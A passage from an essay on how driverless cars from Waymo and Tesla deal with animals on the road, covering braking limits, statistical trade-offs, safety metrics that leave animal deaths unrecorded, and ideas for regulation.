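Hitting a large animal also endangers the people in the car. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger without a seat belt hit a deer in Burlingame, California, and a vehicle was towed, according to NHTSA. A horse weighs several times as much as most deer. If a car had to hit either one horse or five hens, a rule that put people first would usually direct it at the hens because hitting the horse would be more dangerous for people, regardless of what the horse's life is worth.

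Tesla, Waymo's rival, limits its hours partly because of pets. In October 2026 it moved the closing time of its driverless service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* links this problem to Tesla's reliance on cameras, which need light and contrast. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. A few days later Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers", as Price's *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (2026) reports. OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00*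 points out that he gave no figures with his remark about kittens, so the remark doesn't show which company's cars hit fewer animals.

It is also unclear whether driverless cars kill more animals per mile than human drivers. For people, the comparison favours Waymo. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same cities. But few people report hitting a cat, and San Francisco doesn't count the animals that cars kill. In a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a city spokeswoman put the number in the hundreds each year and said the animal control agency's cooler then held 12 cats thought to have been hit in recent weeks.

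### Whether better brakes make the question unnecessary

Many engineers would say that this attention to dilemmas is misplaced. In the collisions just described, earlier detection, harder braking or a lower speed might have saved the animal without anyone having to decide what it was worth. The same measures protect people. When a child ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries, the Los Angeles Times reports. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

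A car that drives more slowly can avoid hitting a horse, a hen or a child without ranking them. Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, and an animal steps out 10 metres ahead. At 20 miles an hour, the car stops in 8.4 metres, short of the animal. At 30, it is still doing about 22 miles an hour when it reaches the animal.

The objection is right that a company with a limited budget would almost certainly save more animals by improving detection at night than by perfecting a rule for choosing between a dog and a goat. But rankings are still necessary. Evans and colleagues argue that general principles of safe design work as long as a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. When it can't, those principles don't determine whose claim it should satisfy.

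Such conflicts are also more common than crashes in which a car must hit one of two victims. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan describe a "statistical" trolley problem. A car that keeps a little further from cyclists may drive a little closer to lorries, and over millions of miles this changes who gets hurt. Braking for animals involves a similar trade-off. If a car brakes hard for every pigeon, vehicles behind will sometimes run into it, and if it brakes for nothing smaller than a large dog, it will kill cats. Its makers have to set a limit, and any limit they choose ranks animals, probably by size, even if they think of it as a sensor setting.

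The way companies measure safety can hide such a ranking. The Tempe animal died, yet the summary of the report to NHTSA reads "No Injuries Reported". In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) classed three collisions with small animals as changing a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Change in speed is a sensible measure of danger to passengers but not to small animals, since a car barely slows when it kills a cat. Engineers who worked only to improve such figures could make their cars much safer for people without saving many cats or hens.

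Regulators could expose these rankings by requiring companies to record the species of every animal their cars hit. They would also need the number of miles driven, which companies don't have to disclose, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.
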